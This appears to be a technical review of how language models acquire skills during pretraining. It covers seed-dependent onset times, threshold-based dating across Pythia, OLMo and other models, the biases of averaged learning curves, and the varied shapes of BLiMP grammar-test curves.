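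A small change in the model can only change this error slightly, so the score has no built-in cutoff, yet the runs still formed two groups. A continuous score can still create a false split if it has a steep stretch that gives similar models very different values. But the runs also split when scored by the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct digit, and it is unlikely that all these scores create the same false split.

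Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so in the next experiment Zhao and colleagues repeated only part of the training. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a finished model with about 500 million parameters, and reset its final attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions, with 80 different resets for each mixture.

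| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy of the 80 runs on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Nearly all close to 0% |
| 10% | One group close to 0%, the other at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or above |

A model that scores 0% does worse than chance because it has not learned to reply with one of the options. The split at the 10% mixture is therefore mainly between models that have learned the answer format and models that haven't, and we learn little from it about how models acquire the knowledge the exam is meant to test. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B scored around chance or above in every run with the 10% mixture. This fits the result for addition, although these models were relearning something the original model had already learned.

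To check that the two groups were not an accident of sampling, the researchers used Hartigan's dip test on the models' loss on MMLU questions. Write F(x) for the share of runs whose loss is at most x. The test looks for the single-peaked distribution G that comes closest to F, and measures the largest remaining gap:

D = min over G of max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|.

If all the runs belong to one group, D should be small. For the 10% mixture, D was too large to plausibly be due to chance (p < 0.001). The test rejects a single peak but doesn't show how many groups there are. The distribution of ordinary training loss across 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so the division into groups was specific to the task.

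Runs failed differently on the grammar task, where models had to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler one that moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. Models with 3 layers scored around 70% and mostly applied neither rule consistently. Most 6-layer runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule. The task also shows that averages over seeds do not always change gradually. The average jumped from near 0% to about 80% when 10% of the sentences in one part of the training data favoured the correct rule.

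### Onset dates in ten Pythia runs

Zhao and colleagues tested models after training, so they measured how often a run succeeds but not when. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues looked for the date. They used ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. There were four tests, each consisting of a single prompt:

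- continue a series of numbers that has already appeared once
- complete a word from its earlier occurrence
- give the next entry in a numbered list
- name the person who receives something in a sentence about Mary and John

On the first test, runs of the same size learned to continue the series at different points throughout training, and some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten runs at 160 million parameters passed, as did all ten at 410 million. Larger models also learned earlier on average. Ten runs per size are enough to show that the timing varies, but they give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true failure rate were one in four, all ten runs would still pass about 6% of the time.

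To save computation, Baherwani and colleagues used a binary search. They first checked that the final checkpoint gave the right answer, then tested one in the middle, moving earlier if its answer was right and later if it was wrong. This finds the onset among 154 checkpoints in about eight tests, but only if a model never loses the skill after gaining it. They checked this on their own prompts and found no reversals. Assuming the same for other tasks would be a mistake, because benchmark accuracy in many of the same Pythia runs falls for part of training. If a run learned a skill and then lost it for good, the search would also record it as never having learned the skill.

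A single prompt is a narrow test of a skill. In an appendix, the researchers report that the same run learns to solve different copying prompts at different points in training, which is why they analysed prompts separately. All ten 410-million-parameter runs solved the main copying prompt, but only seven solved every prompt in a larger set. The researchers' comparison of those prompts includes only these seven runs.

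The dates also have limited precision, because most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the correct token was very low at one checkpoint and much higher at the next. A rise that took 10 steps would look the same as one that took 900. The rise was short compared with the full training run, since 1,000 steps is less than 1% of it, but its exact length is unknown.

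Baherwani and colleagues attribute the scatter to the models' starting weights, but a new seed in these runs also changes the order of the training text. EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, has published additional 160-million-parameter runs in which only the starting weights differ. Measuring when the same skills emerge in those runs would show how much of the scatter comes from the starting weights alone.

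### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues then tried to make a skill appear early. An attention head's pattern is a table of weights S, which the head applies to the information V stored at each position to produce the output SV. The researchers gave the same prompt to the checkpoints just before and just after onset. In the earlier model, they replaced S with the later model's table S′, so that the head produced S′V, and left everything else unchanged.

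They replaced one head's pattern at a time and ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct token. Then they replaced the patterns of up to 16 top heads together. This recovered most of the improvement between the two checkpoints, and replacing more heads had a stronger effect. For copying, the model needed two of the important heads, one that had learned to attend to the preceding token and another that had learned to attend to the token to be repeated.

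The earlier model could therefore already use the right attention patterns before it could produce them. This is much better evidence than a coincidence in timing, because changing the patterns changed the answer. However, the new patterns came from a model that already solved the prompt, so they carried part of the solution, and the researchers chose the heads by their effect on that same prompt. On different copying prompts, the two sets of 16 heads overlapped by 23% on average (shared heads divided by all heads in either set), compared with about 5% by chance. In one run the overlap was only 7%, so the prompts may have relied on largely different heads.

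The intervention also makes the skill appear only one checkpoint earlier. It shows what was missing just before onset but not why one run learned the pattern long before another. Models trained on the constructed tasks also took a long and variable time to learn the right positions, which may explain the difference between runs.

### Skills that appear on schedule

Some changes emerge at more consistent times across seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) measured attention to the preceding token in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. This attention emerged at around step 1,000 in every run, slightly earlier in the larger models. A single curve fitted to all the runs accounted for 95% of the variation. Attention to the preceding token is one of the two parts of the copying mechanism, so a model can have it long before it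 solves a particular copying prompt.

Induction heads, the attention heads behind the induction skill that Howe forecast, have predictable dates too. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that they begin to form after about

U = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

training steps, where B is the number of sequences per step, C is the length of each sequence in tokens and T is a constant. Model size made no significant difference. Doubling B brings the date forward by 23% in steps, although the model has by then read about 55% more text. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the configurations with three seeds each, the dates agreed closely.

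Both components appear early and help with almost any ordinary text. Their timing may be regular because the variation between seeds grows with the time a skill takes to appear. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), a study of networks stuck on a loss plateau, found that the standard deviation of the waiting time across seeds was between 22% and 71% of its mean. If the figure were 30% for every skill, the standard deviation would be only 300 steps for a skill that appears around step 1,000, which is barely detectable with Pythia's checkpoints, but 15,000 steps for one that appears around step 50,000. The percentages are rough because the study used three seeds per condition, and nobody has tested this explanation on Pythia.

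Models trained with different random seeds tend to learn things in a similar order, even though the timing of some individual skills varies. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen measured when five runs of a 124-million-parameter model learned a million individual tokens, each in its own context. These times had an average correlation of 0.84 between runs. This supports using thresholds to rank skills, even where a single run gives a poor estimate of when a particular skill will appear.

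### Stable averages and different answers

The main finding of van der Wal and colleagues, who produced the repeated Pythia runs, is that training is largely stable. This seems at first to conflict with the scattered dates. On the tests where the models beat guessing, accuracy followed similar curves in runs of the same model size and began to improve after about step 1,000, whatever the seed. Only two of the fifty runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, departed from this pattern, with spikes in loss and sudden drops in scores.

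The same study also compared the models' individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On a four-option test where each model picks the options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about five questions in eight. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak arose because the models all chose the same wrong answers before they had learned much.

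Two runs can therefore have nearly identical learning curves and still answer different questions correctly. A benchmark score averages many questions, each of which can change from wrong to right at a different point in training, so most of the variation in timing cancels out. Like the average loss in Michaud and colleagues' model, the score can change smoothly even if the result on each question changes abruptly.

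Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found something similar in the models' predictions of ordinary text. Between steps 256 and 2,000, runs with different seeds became less alike, even though every run's loss was falling. Runs of larger models then slowly became more alike again. Runs of the smallest models ended training about as different from each other as they began, and the differences were greatest for rare words.

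The benchmark also affects how stable training looks. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) includes eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. Accuracy varied greatly between seeds on many benchmarks but was fairly stable on HellaSwag. Accuracy still varied substantially between runs that used the same data order and differed only in their starting weights.

Training runs with the same seed can still have different outcomes. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on modular arithmetic and counted a run as successful if it reached 70% on held-out examples. Changing the number of processor threads alters only the order in which the computer adds rounded numbers, but it changed whether the run succeeded in 49 of 300 pairs of otherwise identical runs. The overall success rate did not detectably change.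 Ootani had first concluded from single runs that the thread count controlled whether the network generalized, but that effect disappeared with more seeds.

For a given model size and training method, the point in training when a skill appears follows a distribution, and each run is one sample from it. The distribution is narrow for some early components and wide for many later skills. It also includes the probability that the skill won't appear within the training budget.

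### What an average curve hides

Averaging the learning curves of several seeds seems an obvious way to deal with the scatter. Suppose, however, that each of n runs jumps from 0% to 100%, and that run i does so at time Tᵢ. The average score at time t is then

A(t) = (number of runs with Tᵢ ≤ t) / n.

When each run learns a task abruptly, the average across seeds tracks the share of runs that have already learned it. The slope of that average depends on how far apart the transitions are and doesn't show how fast any run improved. In one of Ootani's experiments, ten runs with different seeds each made a sharp transition at some point between epochs 320 and 760 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples). Their average would climb over more than 400 epochs, and ten networks that all improved slowly over the same period could produce much the same curve.

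Failed runs distort the average further. In a hypothetical set of ten runs, eight jump from 0% to 100% after 20, 25, 30, 35, 45, 60, 80 and 110 thousand steps, and two still score zero when training stops at 143,000. The average curve reaches 50% at 45,000 steps and levels off at 80%, although no single run scores 50% or 80%. The 80% plateau is the share of runs that succeeded.

The eight observed dates average about 51,000 steps, but if the two censored runs would have learned the task at 200,000 and 300,000 steps, the true average is 90,500. The median of all ten runs is 52,500 steps no matter when after the end of training those two runs would have succeeded, so it is the safer summary as long as more than half the runs succeed. Averaging only the successful runs would make small models look faster than they are, since more of their runs fail.

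Psychologists recognized this problem long before language models existed. According to *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning in animals, Krechevsky objected to group averages in the 1930s. In the 1950s, according to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Estes warned that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same average. If people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, the group will appear to learn it gradually.

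*Revisiting Hebb* shows that modelling individual results can reveal details of learning that an average curve hides. In two experiments, people repeatedly recalled lists, one of which kept returning, and their average memory for that list improved gradually. A statistical model of the individual results separately estimated how many people learned the list, when they began and how fast they then improved. Learning started late and then proceeded faster than the average curve suggested. The two experiments differed mainly in how many people learned and when they started.

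Researchers can treat seeds in the same way, by reporting the success rate and the spread of onset times and then aligning the curves at each run's onset. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning* (2024) does this for artificial agents that learn to reach a target by trial and error. The agents made no progress for a random length of time, and the length of this delay had no effect on how they learned afterwards.

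Lining up noisy curves where they cross the threshold will create a small jump in the combined curve, even if every run improved steadily. This is because a run often crosses the threshold when its score happens to be high. Using half of the test questions to date the onset and the other half to plot the score would reduce this effect.

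## Dating many skills by a fixed accuracy threshold

Repeated runs of one model can learn a skill at quite different times, but they tend to learn skills in a similar order. Liu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that different models share this order. They reduced each learning curve to a single date and compared the dates across ten models. They propose that pretraining follows an "implicit curriculum", in which models learn simple skills before combinations of them, even though nobody arranges the training text that way.

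### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

The suite has 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks, most of which chain two or three simple ones. All are scored by exact match.

| Kind of task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, letters | b | B |
| Simple, word forms | run | running |
| Simple, translation | hello | bonjour |
| Simple, knowledge | Afghanistan | Kabul |
| Composite | run | RUNNING |
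| Composite | hello | ruojnob |

Other simple tasks cover arithmetic, logic, pronouns and short reading passages. Some, such as choosing the best definition of a word, come from a battery of psychological tests published in 1976.

The models have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Four are from the Pythia series, three are OLMo 2 models and one is an OLMo 3 model. The other two, Amber and CrystalCoder, are from LLM360, a project that publishes its models' training in full. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints per model over up to a trillion tokens, or 300 billion for Pythia. They give the spacing as 20 billion tokens, which doesn't fit the longer runs, because 20 evenly spaced checkpoints across a trillion tokens are 50 billion apart. With 20 checkpoints and 91 tasks, four or five tasks share each date on average, so the ranking is fairly coarse.

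Some of the tests are also very short. One has five questions, so a model passes an 80% threshold with four correct answers. On the true-or-false logic tests, which have 12 questions each, a model that guessed at random would reach 80% about 2% of the time. Passing by luck adds noise to the dates, but noise normally lowers the correlation between models, so it can't explain a high one.

### The shared order

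Liu and colleagues compared each pair of models by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. With a threshold of 80% accuracy, the correlation averaged 0.81 over all 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and easy pronoun questions came first in every model. Changing the case of letters came next, then word forms, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. The hardest tasks and many composites came last.

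The agreement between models is strong for such a simple method. The order in which Amber's skills reach the threshold correlates at 0.82 to 0.88 with the orders for the three OLMo 2 models, even though Amber and OLMo 2 come from different developers and learned from different text.

Similar size seems to matter more than a shared developer. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, correlates more strongly with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia (0.92) than with the largest OLMo 2 model (0.72). The lowest correlation, 0.64, is between the largest OLMo 2 model and the smallest Pythia.

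### Composite tasks and their components

If models build complex skills out of simple ones, a composite task should not pass the threshold before its components. Liu and colleagues checked 76 cases. In 54 of them (71%), the composite passed no earlier than either component. In 19 it passed before one component, and in 3 before both. If the three tasks passed in random order, with no ties, the composite would come last a third of the time.

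However, part of this pattern follows from exact-match scoring, which penalises chains of steps just as it penalises long answers. If errors are independent, both steps must reach about 89% before the composite reaches 80%, so the composite will cross later even if the model needs no extra learning to combine the steps. Ties also count as the expected order, and with so few checkpoints there are probably many ties.

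All three complete reversals involve giving a first letter, and they may come from a mismatch between the tests. In the simple test, the model has to give the first letter of a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while in the composites it has to give the first letter of one word. A model could therefore pass the composites before the simple test without having skipped a component.

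### Absolute and relative thresholds

Agreement between models depends heavily on how the threshold is defined. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on nine of the models with four definitions.

| Onset date defined by | Mean correlation over 36 pairs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy, held for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
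| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each threshold measures. They suggest that an absolute threshold marks the point where the computation behind a task starts to work, perhaps because the necessary circuit has formed. A relative threshold need not mark that point, since a weak model can pass it early. They add that a stronger model may never pass the same relative threshold, but that can't be right if the threshold is based on each model's own best score, because every model passes 80% of its best by the time it reaches that best.

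A high correlation between models under absolute thresholds can come from similar final accuracies on each task, as well as from similar learning times. In the example from the first section, two tasks improve together but level off at 100% and 60%. At an 80% threshold, the first task gets a date and the second never does. If the ceilings are similar in every model, every model will put the tasks in the same order, even though the tasks improve at the same time. Under a relative threshold the two tasks tie, and noise determines which appears first.

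Relative thresholds are also noisy when a model's best score is low. If a model's best score on a 20-question test is 10%, it reaches half of that with a single correct answer. Some of the drop from about 0.8 to about 0.5 is probably due to dates like this, which are weak evidence about learning. Comparing the definitions only on tasks that every model eventually masters would help separate the explanations, because the best scores would then be nearly equal and the relative thresholds would be well above the noise.

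### The group of tasks never learned

Liu and colleagues place all never-learned tasks in one final group, which may raise the correlations considerably. This is an inference from how rank correlation works, and they don't report testing it, but the possible size of the effect can be calculated.

Suppose two models fail the same share f of the tasks and learn the rest in completely unrelated orders. Spearman's correlation gives tied tasks their average rank, so the whole final group sits at one high rank. With n tasks, the average rank of the final group is n/2 above that of the learned tasks. This gap contributes f(1 − f)n²/4 to the variance of the ranks, and both models share it. The unrelated orders among the learned tasks contribute about (1 − f)³n²/12, which they don't share. The correlation is the shared part divided by the total, which simplifies to

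ρ ≈ 3f / (3f + (1 − f)²).

| Share of tasks that neither model learns | Correlation if the other tasks are in random order |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27 |
| 25% | 0.57 |
| 40% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.86 |

If two models failed the same quarter of the tasks, an overall correlation of 0.81 would require a correlation of only about 0.56 among the tasks they both learned. The effect is smaller when the models fail different tasks, which could be one reason models of similar size agree best. Relative thresholds leave almost no tasks in the final group, so they also remove this source of agreement.

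The final group, made up of unlearned tasks, may not contribute much to the correlation. A threshold of 50% leaves fewer tasks in that group than one of 80%, yet the correlation was higher at 50%. The two definitions also differ in the three-checkpoint rule, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. Recomputing the correlations using only tasks that both models learned would show how much the final group contributes.

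### Moving the dates by changing the start

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used the simple tasks and the 80% threshold to measure the effect of training a model on other data before web text. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of web text from four starting points: random weights, and weights already trained on logical derivations, on strings of nested brackets, or on procedures such as sorting. They kept only the 17 tasks on which at least one of the four versions reached 80%.

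The version that began with logic reached an average accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the version that began with random weights. The threshold is useful here because it lets the benefit be measured in training tokens. But the 36-billion-token difference compares a version that finished at 87.4% with one that fell back below the threshold and finished at 77.3%.

Models with the same final loss can also differ in capability. The versions that began with logic and with brackets had the same design, used the same web text and ended with the same perplexity on held-out text, 11.074, but their average accuracies on the tasks were 87.4% and 80.3%.

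### Predicting whole curves

Liu and colleagues used thresholds to establish the order of tasks, but they used the full learning curves for prediction. They wanted to know whether tasks that a model represents in similar ways also have similar curves. For each task, they extracted a function vector, a list of numbers that summarises the model's internal state while it performs the task. They then held out the curve of one composite task and predicted it from the curves of the others.

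The prediction has the form

â(t) = Σ wᵢ aᵢ(t),

where aᵢ(t) is the accuracy on known task i after t tokens. The weights wᵢ depend only on the function vectors and generally favour the tasks whose vectors are closest to that of the hidden task. They are the same at every point in training, so the predicted curve takes its shape from its neighbours.

Across nine models and 26 composite tasks, R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the method predicted the curve for translating French into English capitals with an R² of 0.99 and an average error of 1.7 percentage points. It did much worse on translating English into French capitals, with an R² of 0.51 and an average error of 6.8 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of close neighbours with a similar curve.

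The predictions depended on other composite tasks. With only simple tasks, the average error grew in every model, by a mean of 13.5 points. For the smallest Pythia it reached 30 points, yet R² was 0.72. An ordinary R² could be at most 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, because an average error of 0.30 implies an average squared error of at least 0.09, and the variance of scores between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25. The reported R² is therefore probably a squared correlation, which can be high when the predicted curve has the right shape but is too high or too low throughout. Such a curve could give the wrong onset date.

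The method also can't forecast skills that a model lacks. Liu and colleagues built the function vectors only from questions the model had answered correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task some of the time.

### Phases without a pass mark

Researchers can also find a shared order of development without using a threshold. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tracked how models predict ordinary words, using 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers, Mamba and RWKV. The last two carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention to look back at earlier words.

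For each checkpoint, they recorded the probability the model gave to each of about 78,000 words in its sentence. They then fitted

log P(word) = b₀ + b₁F + b₅G + bₛS.

F is the logarithm of the word's overall frequency. G is the logarithm of its probability given the previous four words, estimated from counts in a large body of text. S measures how close the word's meaning is to that of the words before it. The coefficients b₁, b₅ and bₛ measure how closely the model's predictions follow F, G and S. Each coefficient has its own curve over training.

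The curves passed through the same three phases in every model. In the first, b₁ rose sharply from around zero, so the models were mainly predicting common words. In the second, b₁ fell while b₅ rose, as the models' predictions came to depend more on the preceding words. In the third, the coefficients levelled off. An onset date for b₁ would record its rise in the first phase but miss its fall in the second.

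The models went through the phases in the same order but at different times. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, while the pattern was reversed for two sizes of GPT-2. The timing still differed when measured in tokens instead of steps. This agrees with the result for the 91 tasks, where models were also more similar in the order they learned tasks than in when they learned them. The phase analysis also avoids the problem of unlearned tasks because it does not require anything to pass a threshold.

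The shared phases, however, describe the learning of basic word prediction better than the learning of more complex skills. At their best, the three factors explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities, and after the earliest steps they always explained at least half. They explained the least in the largest models late in training, which is also when those models began to beat smaller ones on benchmarks. The evidence for the other designs, Mamba and RWKV, is also limited because those models had at most 169 million parameters and trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

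### Dating facts by the last crossing

Liu and colleagues' main analysis dates a task by its first crossing of the threshold. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, instead dates individual facts by the crossing after which the model never drops back. For each fact, the score is a margin m(t), the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a paired wrong answer. The date is

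t* = the first t such that m(s) stays above θ at every tested checkpoint s from t onwards.

This handles forgetting better than a first crossing does. The peak-and-fall model from the first section would have no date, which is more accurate for a skill it lost. But the date depends on when testing stops. A fact that passes the threshold at the last checkpoint counts as permanently learned after one success, and further training could remove a date that seemed settled.

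Picozzi tried to predict these dates from the training text alone, using a formula that combined three statistics: how common each answer is, how often it follows the preceding word, and how often it follows the preceding two words. After fitting the formula on one set of facts, Picozzi applied it unchanged to new ones. The table gives the typical error in each date as a factor, so 2 means the predicted training step was double or half the actual one.

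| Pythia size | Error of the predicted dates | Error when every fact gets the same date | Variation in the margin curves explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1.7 | 2.1 | 79% |
| 160 million | 1.9 | 4.6 | 79% |
| 410 million | 1.9 | 2.0 | 78% |

At 410 million parameters, the formula predicted the curves about as well as it did for the smaller models, but its dates were hardly better than giving every fact the same date. Both results can hold because a date depends only on the part of the curve near the threshold. There, the error in the date is roughly the error in the margin divided by the slope of the curve, so when the margin is rising slowly, a small error in it shifts the date a lot.

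Picozzi also tested what delays the learning of a fact by randomly assigning otherwise identical facts in an artificial language to shallow or deep evidence. With deep evidence, the simpler statistics of the text make the correct and wrong answers look equally likely, so the model has to learn a more complex pattern to tell them apart. Picozzi compared when the first 10% to 20% of facts had been acquired, which can be measured even if many facts never are. Reaching that point took about 4.3 times as many steps for facts with the deepest evidence as for those with the shallowest. A second experiment, with three transformer designs and two other artificial languages, found delays of 1.75 to 2.86 times.

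However, the margin, which measures the model's relative preference between the two answers, began to shift at about the same time for deep and shallow facts. The model then took much longer to settle on the correct answer when the evidence was deep. A reader who saw only the dates might wrongly conclude that the model started learning the deep facts later.

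## Different curve shapes within one family of tasks

Tests of similar grammatical skills can have learning curves of different shapes, as Picozzi's shallow and deep facts do. Researchers have followed dozens of closely related grammar tests through single training runs. Scores on some tests rose immediately and then leveled off, some stayed flat before climbing, and others fell after a good start.

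### How BLiMP works

BLiMP, the source of the sentence pairs in Muckatira and colleagues' experiments, is the usual material for this work. It has 67 tests of 1,000 pairs each, sorted into 12 grammatical groups. In one pair, "Galileo had talked to Bell" is acceptable and "This car had talked to Bell" is not. As in those experiments, the model is right if it finds the acceptable sentence more probable, so guessing gives 50%. The probability of a sentence comes from the probabilities of its words:

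log P(sentence) = Σ log P(wordᵢ | the words before it).

The model doesn't have to follow instructions or write an answer, so the method works even on the first checkpoints of a run. Scores below chance also have a clear meaning. A model that scores 20% gives the higher probability to the wrong sentence in four pairs out of five. It has learned something that lowers its score on this test, so a BLiMP curve can fall because of learning.

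### Nine shapes

Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, classified 670 learning curves, one for each of ten models on each of the 67 tests. They trained four of the models themselves, using the Llama design with 3 or 11 million parameters and 10 or 100 million tokens of conversation, film dialogue, books and Wikipedia. The other six were Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each curve has 19 checkpoints from one pass over the training text, ten of them in the first tenth of training.

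| Shape | Course of the score | What an onset date would record |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | Rises quickly at first, then levels off | The early rise, which is most of the change |
| S-shape | Flat, then a fast rise, then flat | A point on the rise |
| U-shape | Starts at a medium level, dips, then recovers and improves | The start or the recovery, but not the dip |
| Stable | Hardly changes | The first checkpoint, or nothing |
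| Inverted U | Rises to a peak, falls, then levels off | The rise only |
| Reversed U | Dips and settles below its starting level | The start, if anything |
| Reversed S | Starts well, drops fast and never recovers | The start |
| Reversed power law | Falls towards the end of training | Whatever came before the fall |
| Oscillating | Never settles | The first of several crossings |

Bunzeck and Zarrieß call the first four shapes well-behaved and the other five ill-behaved. The shares were as follows.

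| Shape | Four small Llama models | Six Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| S-shape | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| Stable | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| U-shape | 12.3% | 4.0% |
| Ill-behaved | 27.2% | 22.4% |

In more than a fifth of the Pythia curves, the score either fell without recovering or never stabilized. The first threshold crossing is most misleading in these cases.

The Pythia column averages six very different models, and its 13% figure for S-shaped curves doesn't match any of them. In the smallest model, 47.8% of the curves were S-shaped and none followed a power law. The four largest models had no S-shaped curves, and more than half of their curves followed a power law. All of Pythia's S-shaped curves therefore came from the two smallest models.

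Bunzeck and Zarrieß classified the curve shapes by eye, with a fitted polynomial as an aid, so another reader might classify borderline cases differently. They also give two cut-offs for a stable curve, a standard deviation below 0.2 in one place and below 0.02 in another. They almost certainly meant 0.02, because with a limit of 0.2, a curve that spent half its checkpoints at 50% and half at 85% would count as stable, since its standard deviation is 0.175.

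The models also differ in how finely their checkpoints cover early learning. One per cent of a Pythia run is 3 billion tokens, 30 times as much text as any of the small Llama models was trained on in total. If a large Pythia model's performance stays flat briefly and then rises before the first few checkpoints, its S-shaped curve will look like a power law or even a stable line.

### Opposite curves beneath a calm average

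The largest Pythia model's average score on each group of grammar tests mostly rose during the first 4% to 5% of training and then stayed fairly level. Scores on individual tests within a group were often less steady. In some groups, such as agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this sketch", "these sketches"), the curves stayed close together. In others, such as subject–verb agreement, some curves rose while others fell. In the smaller models, two such curves were sometimes almost mirror images, with one at its highest when the other was at its lowest.

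A preference for one answer can produce this pattern. Suppose that the correct verb is "is" throughout one test and "are" throughout another, and that the model's preference for "is" changes by d(t) over training. The two scores are roughly

a₁(t) = 0.5 + d(t) and a₂(t) = 0.5 − d(t),

and their average is 0.5 whatever d(t) does. The model could go from no preference to choosing "is" every time without moving the average at all. Averages over seeds hide individual runs in a similar way, but more seeds would not help here, because every run may have the same pair of opposite curves.

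A test's grammatical group is only a partial guide to the shape of its learning curve. Bunzeck and Zarrieß described each curve by its 18 changes from one checkpoint to the next and plotted all the curves on a two-dimensional map. Within some groups, including determiner–noun agreement and subject–verb agreement, the curves tended to lie near one another. Curves for quantifiers (words such as "every" and "most") and for irregular word forms showed no pattern.

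*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* averages its tests of verb, noun and pronoun forms into one curve for each model. The Pythia curves have three clear phases: a flat start, a climb that begins before 100 million tokens, and a plateau that begins somewhere between 1 and 10 billion tokens. On the plateau, the correct form is about 30 to 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The average describes the typical test well, but it hides the rare tests on which the wrong form remains more probable.

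### Abrupt gains on reasoning puzzles

The same problem appears outside grammar. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in the style of ARC, a well-known reasoning benchmark. Each puzzle has several pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. A program can generate any number of new examples of each puzzle type, with the same rule but different colours, positions and sizes.

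They finetuned three small language models of different designs on these puzzles and tested 20 checkpoints of each on 20 new puzzles per type. For Qwen3-1.7B, the median accuracy across puzzle types rose quickly to about 45% and then stayed between 40% and 45%. But individual types differed widely. Some jumped from failure to high accuracy between checkpoints, and 11 stayed at zero throughout. Accuracy ended higher than it began on 164 types and lower on one.

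These counts come only from new puzzles of types the model had practised. On the original ARC puzzles, the same model's score fluctuated between 0.25% and 3.5% without steadily improving. The model would therefore seem to have learned to solve such puzzles if it were tested on practised types, but to have learned almost nothing if it were tested on the original benchmark.

The count of 164 also leaves out the shape of the curves, because it compares only the first checkpoint with the last. A type counts as improved if it gains one correct answer out of 20, even if its accuracy climbed from zero to 80% and then fell back to 5%. With 20 puzzles, a score has a standard deviation of about 11 points when the true accuracy is 50%, so many of the smaller rises and falls are probably noise. Jumps from zero to high accuracy are too large to be noise.

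### A shared order does not imply a shared shape

Liu, Sun and colleagues found that different models learn 91 tasks in a similar order. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues had found something similar for grammar, without using a threshold, in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021). At each checkpoint, they correlated the model's accuracies on all 67 BLiMP tests with those of other models. The correlations among four small GPT-2 models with different seeds were very high after 10,000 steps. The correlation between a small and a larger GPT-2 was above 0.9 at equal perplexity.

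Models were most alike when their average scores were equal, and grew less alike as the gap between their scores widened. Choshen and colleagues concluded that learning follows roughly a single dimension, so a model's average score is enough to predict which tests it has mastered. This is good support for ranking tests. But they also found groups of tests on which accuracy fell during training, in some cases almost to zero. The two findings are compatible, because a test can have the same rank in every model while its score falls in all of them.

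Part of the agreement between models may come from word frequency rather than grammar. Choshen and colleagues also tested a program that uses only how common each word is. It solved seven BLiMP tests perfectly, scored 98.1% on another and got 0% on eight. Any network that has learned word frequencies will tend to do well on the first eight and badly on the others, so two networks can have a similar order of scores across the tests before either has learned a grammatical rule. But frequency can't explain all of the agreement, because even at the start of training, the small GPT-2 succeeded on four of the eight tests where the frequency program scored 0%.

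The network then relied less on word frequency alone. Early on, its pattern of successes resembled that of a model that uses the preceding words but ignores their order. Later it became more like that of models that predict each word from the exact sequence of the last few words, but this resemblance also weakened with further training.

### Three rules for choosing a verb

Such changes of strategy can explain why curves for one grammatical rule move in opposite directions. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested subject–verb agreement in the repeated Pythia runs. Some of their sentences have a distracting second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete near the bikes is", where the verb must agree with "athlete".

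Average accuracy across all sentence types improved little until between steps 256 and 512, then rose gradually in the smaller models and faster in the larger ones. The curves for individual sentence types showed more abrupt changes that began earlier. At first the models almost always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", whatever the subject. Then they began to match the verb to the nearest noun. Accuracy improved on every sentence type only later.

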